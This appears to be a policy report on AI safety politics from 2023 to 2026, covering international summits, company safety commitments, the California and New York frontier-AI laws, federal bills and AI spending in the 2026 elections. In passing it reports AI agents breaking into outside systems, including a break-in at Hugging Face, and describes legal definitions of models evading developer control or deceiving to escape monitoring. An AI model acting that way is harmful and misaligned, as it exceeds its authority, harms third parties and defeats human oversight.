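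Congress has supported the centre more than the White House has. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in law, under what would be its fourth name. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year until 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. Congress would still have to vote separately each year to provide the authorized money, so the law would protect the centre from abolition but would not guarantee its funding. It might not protect the centre's independence either, unless Congress also required it to publish its findings.

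Most of the leading companies are American, which gives the American office an advantage that more funding cannot buy for the British one. Britain depends on the companies' goodwill and could lose access to a model if Washington or the developer objected.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Sunak held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its greatest success was bringing China and the United States together. Both signed the summit's declaration, joining the other signatories in accepting that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. None of the declarations from Bletchley or the later summits is a treaty, so countries could ignore them without breaking any law.

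| Summit | Main result | American and British position |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU recognized catastrophic risks and backed a scientific report | Both signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU agreed to link their safety institutes, and 16 companies made promises | Both signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI | Neither signed |
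| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration mainly about access to AI and its economic benefits | Both signed |

The summits dropped "safety" from their title after the first meeting. France hosted the AI Action Summit and used it largely to attract investment. Vice President JD Vance said in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. Startups Magazine reports that the United States and Britain cited national security and global governance when they refused to sign the Paris declaration. Both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which asked even less of them on catastrophic risk. The summits have continued through several changes of host and government, and another is due in Switzerland in 2027, but they no longer serve their founders' purpose.

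American policy leaves little room for it to recover that purpose. On September 23, 2026, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that might hold back innovation, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley.

The scientific report has stayed closer to its original aim. Bengio leads about a hundred experts who summarize the evidence on what advanced AI can do, what could go wrong and how well the safeguards work. They recommend no policies, which makes it easier for governments that disagree with each other to support the report. They published an interim version for the Seoul summit, a full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. The United States reportedly withheld its backing from the second. The British institute provides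 the report's staff, so the report's survival depends heavily on one government's budget.

Advocates deserve more credit for the summits' early agenda than for the summits themselves. Sunak wanted a leading role for Britain after Brexit, and AI was an obvious field in which to seek one. But a summit on AI in 2023 could easily have dealt with jobs, copyright and investment, as the later ones did. The movement, or at least people it had persuaded, chose to focus on the most dangerous models.

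### Promises the companies could take back

The first promises came from a deal with the White House. In July 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to security testing "carried out in part by independent experts", but that the deal did not settle who would audit the systems or hold the companies to account. The White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that eight more joined in September, and Apple followed in 2024. Outside researchers later scored all 16 companies on the public evidence up to the end of 2024, giving OpenAI 83 per cent and Apple 13 per cent.

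The promises at Seoul in May 2024 were more demanding. The British and South Korean governments negotiated them, but the core idea came from the movement. Anthropic had published a "responsible scaling policy" in September 2023, with advice from Christiano's centre. Under the policy, the company would test each model for dangerous abilities, such as substantial help in making a biological weapon. If a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would pause unless stronger safeguards were ready. At Seoul, 16 companies from America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East promised to publish their own thresholds. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

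Most of the 16 companies eventually published some form of safety framework, though several missed the deadline of the Paris summit. Each company set its own thresholds and decided whether its models had crossed them. The commitments were not legally binding. A 2025 California law now requires the largest developers to publish such a framework, but it does not require them to promise to stop if a model crosses their thresholds.

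In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one careful company stopped while less careful ones continued. Under its new policy, Anthropic promises regular public reports on risk and separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The argument has some force, since a pause by one company does little if its rivals continue, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. By 2026 Anthropic had more to lose by keeping it. Anthropic might reply that it has not broken the Seoul text, which lets it set its own thresholds, but that mostly confirms how little the text required.

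The company whose founders were closest to the movement decided that it could not keep the movement's strongest promise. No new president or donor forced this change, and only the company's own leadership had to agree to it. Of the four results, this one most clearly fails the survival test.

The next set of promises was weaker. On September 29, 2026, after months of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the companies also promised to monitor their models' alignment, a word that hardly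 anyone in government had used before 2023. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but neither he nor the companies announced a way to enforce it, and more than a month later the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. Fortune had pointed out the same gap in July 2023.

### Whether first impressions still work

Leicht argued after the Paris summit that the movement had to stop relying on the method that had worked with Sunak. In 2023 politicians knew they understood little about AI, and the few experts who could explain it could include a warning in the explanation. By 2025 most politicians had heard the explanation and thought, often wrongly, that they understood the subject. They could also look up which side an expert had taken in earlier fights over regulation, so few advocates still seemed neutral. Republicans who learned that Biden's officials had wanted the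 same policy had a reason to reject it.

He thought the movement had little to replace that access. Voters told pollsters they supported AI safety rules but did not rank them among their priorities. Democrats had hardly defended Biden's order or the institute, so the movement suffered from its association with them without getting their help. Quiet bipartisan deals were possible only for cheap policies, which ruled out slowing AI development.

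The September 2026 accord is good evidence for his view. Amodei, the most prominent company head calling for slower development, was among those who met the president that day to discuss safety. The meeting produced a page of voluntary promises, which Amodei described as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". In 2023, similar access had helped produce a compulsory reporting rule.

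The evidence from other countries is more mixed. Leung went to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and the country opened its own AI security centre the next year. Leicht limited his claim to the major AI powers, so Australia does not refute it, but it suggests the old method still works on governments that take up the subject late. Britain also fits his account badly. He warned that renaming safety as security would fool nobody unless the agenda changed too, yet the British institute changed its name and kept most of the work advocates cared about.

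Events in Washington in May and June of 2026 are harder to reconcile with Leicht's argument. An administration that had dismissed AI safety began arranging to test models before release, weeks after Anthropic had shown what Mythos could do to computer networks. Experts with good briefings had not achieved this in the previous year. Leicht had allowed that a serious incident might change the politics, but thought it unwise to wait for one, since the first could be a catastrophe. He was too pessimistic about what was politically possible, but probably right about the method, because officials who had not been persuaded by argument acted once the danger was demonstrated. The policy's focus also narrowed from AI that escapes human control to hacking.

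Some advocates have responded by turning to the public. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) announces Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. Leicht opposes a mass movement. He fears, as quoted in Transformer, that "reductive overtones" would capture it and that it would push misguided proposals. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, thinks insiders underestimate what ordinary people can understand. Leicht would prefer advocates to give up some of their 2023 demands in exchange for support from both parties, but he does not settle which ones in his essay.

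## AI safety bills in California, New York and Congress

Advocates also lobbied state legislators, who could pass binding laws without waiting for the federal government. They wanted companies to have to write down how they test their most powerful models for catastrophic dangers, follow those procedures, and answer to the government if they don't. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, said his 2024 bill would legally require the testing that companies had already agreed to with President Biden and other leaders, CalMatters (2024) reported. Since then, two states have passed versions of these requirements, and members of Congress have drafted several more.

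### What SB 1047 would have required

Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order, if the computing cost more than $100 million. In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) gave the developer of such a model duties at each stage:

1. Before training the model, the developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and publish a safety protocol with any trade secrets removed.
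2. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
3. After release, the developer had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. From 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor every year.

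Developers would have judged the risk of a model themselves and could have released it without the state's permission, but the attorney general could have sued those that neglected their duties. If a violation hurt people, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum fines would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

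The bill also divided AI safety advocates from many open-source developers. A company that released a model for anyone to download would have had to take reasonable care that copies modified by other people did not pose an unreasonable risk. Wiener limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, and the bill reserved one of nine seats on a new Board of Frontier Models for the open-source community. Critics still expected the bill to discourage companies from sharing their models.

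### The campaign and the veto

In California, outside groups often "sponsor" a bill, meaning they propose it, help write it and lobby for it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) names three sponsors. Only one, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, came directly out of the AI safety movement. It was the political arm of the group behind the one-sentence statement on extinction. Encode Justice was a youth organization that had started in 2020 by opposing the use of algorithms in bail decisions, and Economic Security California Action worked mostly on incomes and corporate power.

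Musk, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer, supported the bill. Meta, OpenAI and a business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. In the chamber's flyer to legislators, *Vote “No” on SB 1047* (2024), the coalition argued for a national approach and pointed out that many of its members had signed the White House's voluntary commitments. Bengio replied that companies could not be left to "grade their own homework", according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. Anthropic took a position in between. After Wiener accepted several amendments, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden".

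The California Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Bustamante of the European Audiovisual Observatory. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it imposed strict standards on the largest models even when people used them for basic tasks.

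Newsom's objection to a size threshold was probably not decisive, because the bill he signed a year later used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It also limited the main duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He signed it even though the Chamber of Commerce and its allies made the same objection, citing the small Chinese company DeepSeek. The bigger difference was that the new bill no longer specified how safe a model had to be.

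### What survived

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to lead a working group on frontier models. One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report recommended requiring companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to follow it. Newsom signed the bill exactly one year after the veto.

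New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill that June, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, led by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. It banned large developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to change it. She complained in a memorandum that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The changes she signed in March 2026 replaced much of the bill with California's wording.

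| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) | RAISE Act (final version, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety protocol and follow it | Kept | Kept |
| Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Dropped | Dropped |
| Be able to shut the model down | Dropped | Dropped |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Dropped | Dropped |
| Report incidents within 72 hours | Weakened to 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Kept, with the same 24-hour rule |
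| Protect employees and contractors who report dangers | Weakened to cover only employees who work on safety risks | Dropped |
| Create a Board of Frontier Models | Replaced by yearly advice from the state's technology department | Replaced by a new office that can write rules |
| Fine of up to 10 per cent of computing cost, then 30 per cent | Weakened to $1 million per violation | Weakened to $1 million, then $3 million |

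Both laws also added duties for developers, who must publish a report with each new frontier model. The largest must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They may not make materially false statements about those risks. In New York, a large developer must also keep a current disclosure statement on file and help pay for the office that supervises it. The statement is more like a registration than a licence, because the office does not approve individual models.

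Both laws mainly require a company to follow its own safety framework, which the company may change. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer that makes an important change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and nothing in the law prevented it.

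### How much of this the movement achieved

Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53 too, this time with the Secure AI Project, another AI safety group. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists 56 supporters, counting Encode three times under slightly different names. Many of the others are small AI safety organizations that few legislators would have recognized, but the list also includes the state's labour federation, the Service Employees International Union, parents' groups and the University of California. Some of these supporters stood to benefit directly, because the bill set up a 14-member body to plan a public computing cluster, preferably at the university, and gave three of the seats to labour representatives.

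Anthropic's support made it harder for opponents to call the bill unworkable. The bill also required little change from Anthropic, which told legislators that it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and other leading companies already followed. A law would stop competitors from saving money by abandoning those practices. Anthropic was an industry ally in the same sense as the DNA companies that want compulsory screening.

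The companies that still objected got much of what they wanted. During 2025, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed the outside audits planned from 2030, and dropped whistleblower protections for contractors. Encode told CalMatters, in *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments.

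The votes suggest that these concessions were mainly for the governor. SB 53 passed its final Senate vote 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), close to SB 1047's 30 to 9. Opposition in the Assembly fell from 16 votes to 7, but the stronger SB 1047 had passed there too. California's legislature has not overridden a governor's veto in more than forty years, so Newsom's agreement mattered most.

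The movement's influence is clearest in the subject of the law. Newsom wrote in his veto message that he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days, on specific, known risks, so California was going to regulate AI anyway. But SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and no union or parents' group was asking the state to address that risk. Without the movement, California probably would not have had a law on catastrophic AI risk in 2025. Newsom and the companies largely determined how strict it was.

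New York is similar, although Bores, a former software engineer, deserves much of the credit there. He and Wiener both ran for Congress in 2026, in races that attracted AI-related election spending.

### Attempts to override the states

Companies that disliked state AI laws could try to override them all at once through federal preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a tax and spending bill. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort in the Senate, tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with him and then withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

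The margin is misleading in the same way as the European Parliament's vote on software patents. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once he could no longer save it. Most of the pressure came from state attorneys general, Republican governors, children's groups and musicians worried about AI imitations of their voices. AI safety groups belonged to this coalition but could hardly have won without its other members.

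Supporters of preemption tried to attach it to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. But a president cannot repeal a state law, and the order left existing ones in place. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, and SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026.

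In 2026 the debate shifted to what Congress should offer in exchange for overriding state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, which one safety group said did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July they and several colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would have set national rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, partly to avoid differing state laws.

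Advocates refused the trade. In an open letter to Senate leaders on September 16, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they asked for binding government standards and independent audits. They wanted any federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed. The signers included Encode, the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by then.

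In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious federal bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. It calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable", which is fair, since the House had voted only 19 months earlier to suspend state AI laws for ten years. But Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill, and if its supporters need Republican votes, they may have to offer preemption again.

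### Enforcement so far

Only California's law, SB 53, is in force. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them in that case. Such disputes are likely to recur because each company writes the framework that the attorney general has to enforce.

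On November 16, California sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the state called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. That sounds more like an ordinary negligence claim than a claim under SB 53, which requires a company to follow its published safeguards but does not require them to be adequate. The suit is therefore weak evidence that the new law is working.

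SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. A "critical safety incident" under the law generally has to involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 would have covered any model that acted without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. California's emergency office must begin publishing yearly summaries of incident reports in January 2027.

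### The federal bills in December 2026

The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require testing of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Anthropic had been privately circulating a draft of a fourth proposal until *Politico* published it on October 16.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | Anthropic's draft |
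|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backers | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two House Democrats and one Republican | Anthropic |
| Approval before release | No general requirement | Required for advanced models | Models must meet federal standards, and officials can block release | None, and officials would need a court to block a model |
| Who tests | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government staff inside the companies | Evaluators who need no licence |
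| State laws | Stronger ones stand | Stronger ones stand | Stronger ones stand | Overrides some |

The SAFE AI Act also has the most ambitious liability rule, which would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. If an agent broke into a stranger's network without instructions, for example, the developer could be liable for the damage. By contrast, New York's law expressly gives victims no right to sue under it, and California's relies on fines sought by the attorney general.

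The same draft would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. No earlier bill had come so close to the slowdown that the movement's open letter asked for in 2023. Hashim and colleagues mainly criticize the draft because most of it would not take effect for 18 months, though the power to issue emergency orders would start almost at once.

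Anthropic had been an ally on SB 53, but its draft disappointed many advocates, who thought the company was now helping to weaken the next law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. According to The Next Web, officials would have had to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

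None of these proposals has become law. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and the bills already introduced will lapse when this Congress ends. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump can veto any bill it passes.

### Whether a weak law leads to a stronger one

Supporters of SB 53 hoped it would be a first step. Its opening findings say "additional legislation may be needed" if smaller companies' models become dangerous, and each year officials must recommend updates to its definitions. New York then went further than California in some respects, with shorter deadlines for reporting incidents, higher fines for repeat violations and an office that can add reporting requirements without a new vote.

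But New York is also the best evidence for the opposite view. Its legislature had already passed a ban on unreasonably risky models, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut those fines by 90% and adopted California's revenue threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states. Hochul used it to replace a stricter bill, but she might have vetoed that bill if she had not had California's text to fall back on, so SB 53 may have saved the New York law as well as weakened it.

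The federal bills of December 2026 are much stronger than SB 53, but the state law probably did not cause their added strength. In their September letter, advocates based their case on that summer's AI incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. SB 53 may still have helped by giving drafters definitions to copy and showing that companies could comply with a law on catastrophic risk.

Weak state laws have therefore not prevented further legislation, mainly because other legislatures remained free to act. A weak federal law that overrode the states would be far more dangerous to the movement, because it would remove the stronger rules already in force, and veto players in Washington could then block any improvement. Hashim fears that Anthropic's draft would have this effect.

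Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits from SB 53 in 2025, and New York's final law does not include one either. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has now brought the idea back by giving frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. That deadline lacks the protection a state statute would have given it.

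## AI safety money in the 2026 American elections

By 2026, supporters and opponents of AI regulation were also spending money to influence who would be elected to vote on these bills. The AI safety movement, which had relied mostly on advice and private access, was new to elections, and its opponents began spending on them first.

### Who paid, and what they wanted

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists the network's biggest donors as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million with his wife, Anna. The network wanted a single federal law that would regulate AI lightly and override state laws. It copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which rewarded friendly candidates in both parties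 and spent heavily against a few unfriendly ones.

Public First followed some months later to oppose it. The network wants binding rules for companies that build frontier models, with support from both Republicans and Democrats. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's non-profit arm, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending its donation on elections, though a gift that pays for other work can free up money for campaigns.

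Two newer groups mainly tried to defeat candidates. Guardrails Alliance got its money from AI company employees and from unions of teachers and professors. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy led Tomorrow Together, which drew on Democratic donors. Gage calls both groups "AI Populists" because they object less to the technology than to who controls it. They want candidates to see the AI industry's money as a liability. Only Public First clearly came out of the movement this report follows, although news reports often count these two as AI safety groups as well.

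Some individuals gave separately. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, gave to both parties. He said he did not want AI money to influence candidates the way crypto money had in 2024 (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*).

### Why the totals differ

Published totals range from $48 million to $250 million because they cover different things. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives the most useful figure for the AI groups' spending over the whole cycle, $79 million.

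| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs, whole cycle | White |
| $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate seats, whole cycle | Stan |
| $72.3 million | AI super PACs' spending for or against candidates, as recorded by November 6 | Gage |
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only | Sledge |
| $48 million | AI safety groups and individual donors, by mid-October | Curi |

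The first two figures are consistent, because cryptocurrency companies account for about $170 million of the $250 million. Gage's total is lower than Stan's partly because official filings were incomplete. In the South Carolina Senate race, for example, they listed $3.2 million from Leading the Future's network, while press reports put it at $4.8 million. Gage's total consists of $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from the safety and populist groups, which wanted regulation and spent about 60 per cent more. Curi's figure is not comparable, because it includes donations from individual AI researchers.

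Most of the money went into the primaries. The two big networks spent $50.7 million on them, leaving at most about $28 million of the $79 million total for the general election. Leading the Future spent only about $10 million of that, mostly on safe seats.

In late October, Sledge calculated that just 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that nearly three-quarters of the two industries' combined money went to competitive races. The difference is mostly due to the cryptocurrency companies' heavy spending on the Ohio Senate race.

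### The Bores race

The two networks spent $21.3 million, more than two-fifths of their primary money, on a single House seat in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the June primary effectively chose its next representative. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a candidate who had co-written New York's RAISE Act. Stan puts Public First's spending in support of Bores at about $15 million, but Sledge's total implies about $13 million, so the higher figure may include allied groups.

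Far more AI money supported Bores than opposed him, but he still finished second to Micah Lasher, so the larger spending did not decide the race. Leading the Future's attacks may have hurt him, but nobody can say whether he would have won without them, because voters had other reasons to choose between the candidates.

Leading the Future gained little on policy, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in the autumn he endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The attacks could still have been worth the money if they had frightened other politicians away from the subject. Bores told the Intercept that all this money had made AI a more prominent issue, according to *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). He has an obvious reason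 to think so, but later events support his view.

Eliosoff started giving because he had seen Leading the Future's early fundraising and campaigning. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. A spokesman for Ron Conway, another large donor, said Conway regretted giving anything. Leading the Future reported no new donations between July and September, and in October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

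### The November results

On November 3 Democrats won both houses of Congress. Gage sorts the best-known AI-funded races by network:

| Network | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Backed three Republicans in competitive races | All three lost |
| Public First, Democratic arm | Backed Scott Wiener and three others | All four won |
| Public First, Republican arm | Backed Senator Pete Ricketts and four others | Ricketts won and the others lost |
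| Tomorrow Together | Opposed six Republicans | All six lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed four Republicans and a Democrat | All five lost |

Leading the Future's biggest loss was in South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews beat Darline Graham after calling her "Data Center Darline". The network did better in safe seats. It also beat Public First in Florida's 25th district, where it backed the Democrat Jared Moskowitz and Public First backed his Republican opponent, Scott Singer.

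Gage describes the populists' record as "11 for 11", but that counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him. They defeated ten people, nine of them Republicans.

### Whether the money defeated anyone

Republicans lost almost everywhere in 2026. The day after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 of the 435 House seats. By some measures, this was the Democrats' best result since Watergate. A group that opposed vulnerable Republicans that year could have had a near-perfect record without changing any votes.

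Public First's results are the most useful evidence because the network backed candidates from both parties for the same reason. Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, so party seems to have mattered much more than a candidate's position on AI or Public First's help. Leading the Future's results fit this pattern. Its three losing candidates in competitive races were all Republicans, while Moskowitz is a Democrat.

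Ricketts and Jimmy Gomez are the main exceptions. Ricketts won in Nebraska, but Fairshake had spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent, so Public First can't claim much of the credit. Gomez, in Los Angeles, was the Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, and a national swing to the Democrats does not explain his loss. But he had kept his seat by fewer than three points in 2022, so he was already vulnerable. Wiener's win is weak evidence about the national swing, because San Francisco would have elected a Democrat in any year. But Wiener wrote California's AI safety law, so having him in Congress is more valuable to the movement than one more sympathetic vote.

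A better test would compare the targeted Republicans with similar Republicans whom the AI groups did not target. If the targets did noticeably worse, the ads probably had some effect, but the comparison would not show which ads were responsible. In Ohio, for instance, Husted lost to Sherrod Brown, who had called him "the face of data centers" throughout the campaign.

The money may influence legislators more than it influenced voters. In 2024 Fairshake benefited from the belief that it had beaten Brown, whether or not it had. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the AI industry's super PACs less after this election. That could help a safety bill pass even if the ads changed few votes, but another election could revive that fear just as quickly.

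### How much voters cared about AI

An NBC exit poll cited by Gage found that 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. A *New York Times*/Siena poll less than two weeks before the election found that under 0.5 per cent named either as their most important issue, which put AI joint 19th. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that 22 per cent named the economy.

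The two results are compatible because people could rate many issues as important in the first question but had to name one in the second. If every voter considered the economy, corruption and AI major factors but put the economy first, AI would score 100 per cent on the first question and zero on the second.

The exit poll's wording raised AI's score in other ways too. It named AI, whereas respondents to the *Times*/Siena question had to think of it themselves. It also combined AI with data centers, so someone angry about an electricity bill could answer yes without worrying about dangerous models. The 56 per cent includes everyone who chose "major" as well as those who chose "crucial".

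AI also scored low in other polls that asked for one answer. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 per cent picked it as the country's most important problem. AI came last, at 1 per cent, on the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan's list of what drove people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). About four in ten voters in an Associated Press poll said they were voting to oppose Trump (EconoTimes, 2026, *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose*).

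None of these questions measures how many votes AI changed. A lifelong Democrat can sincerely call AI a major factor and still vote as she always has. The Center for AI Safety has an incentive to claim an effect, but its newsletter *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) says that AI's influence on the results is unclear and that more people cited other factors, such as corruption and the cost of living.

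Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that a small number of intense voters can matter more than a large number of mildly concerned ones. Hashim and colleagues compare AI with abortion and gun safety, which have seldom been most people's top issue but have swung elections. They also note that technology and AI ranked sixth among subjects in Democratic advertising, and that an ad in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of human extinction. Campaigns don't usually spend money on subjects they think voters will ignore. But the attacks the party suggested focused on Republicans who had supported $80 billion in tax breaks for data center developers, a much more familiar complaint.

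### What the data center votes mean for frontier models

Voters sided against the industry on 40 of the 41 local ballot measures about data centers. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 27 measures against data centers that passed, including five full bans and twelve partial ones, and 13 measures in favour that failed. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review of certain developments.

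The national swing to the Democrats cannot easily explain these results. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at a *Newsweek* event that Democrats and Republicans in the places that restricted data centers voted much the same way. But the 41 measures are not a fair sample of the country, because a town usually votes on a data center when residents are already fighting over one. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counts 21 of the measures in Ohio, including four about land in one city, Wilmington. Nine of the 41 were non-binding.

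People mostly objected to data centers because of electricity bills, water use, noise and pollution. A town that keeps a data center out has what it voted for, and it gains nothing more if the company has to test its next model for dangerous abilities. Technology journalist Casey Newton warns that companies can build elsewhere, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). He also notes that public anger at social media after 2016 never led Congress to regulate it meaningfully.

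The local votes could still affect frontier models by limiting the computing power available to train them. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans might affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data center capacity. Advocates of slower AI development would welcome such a limit, but it would not require anyone to test a model, and companies might move the work abroad.

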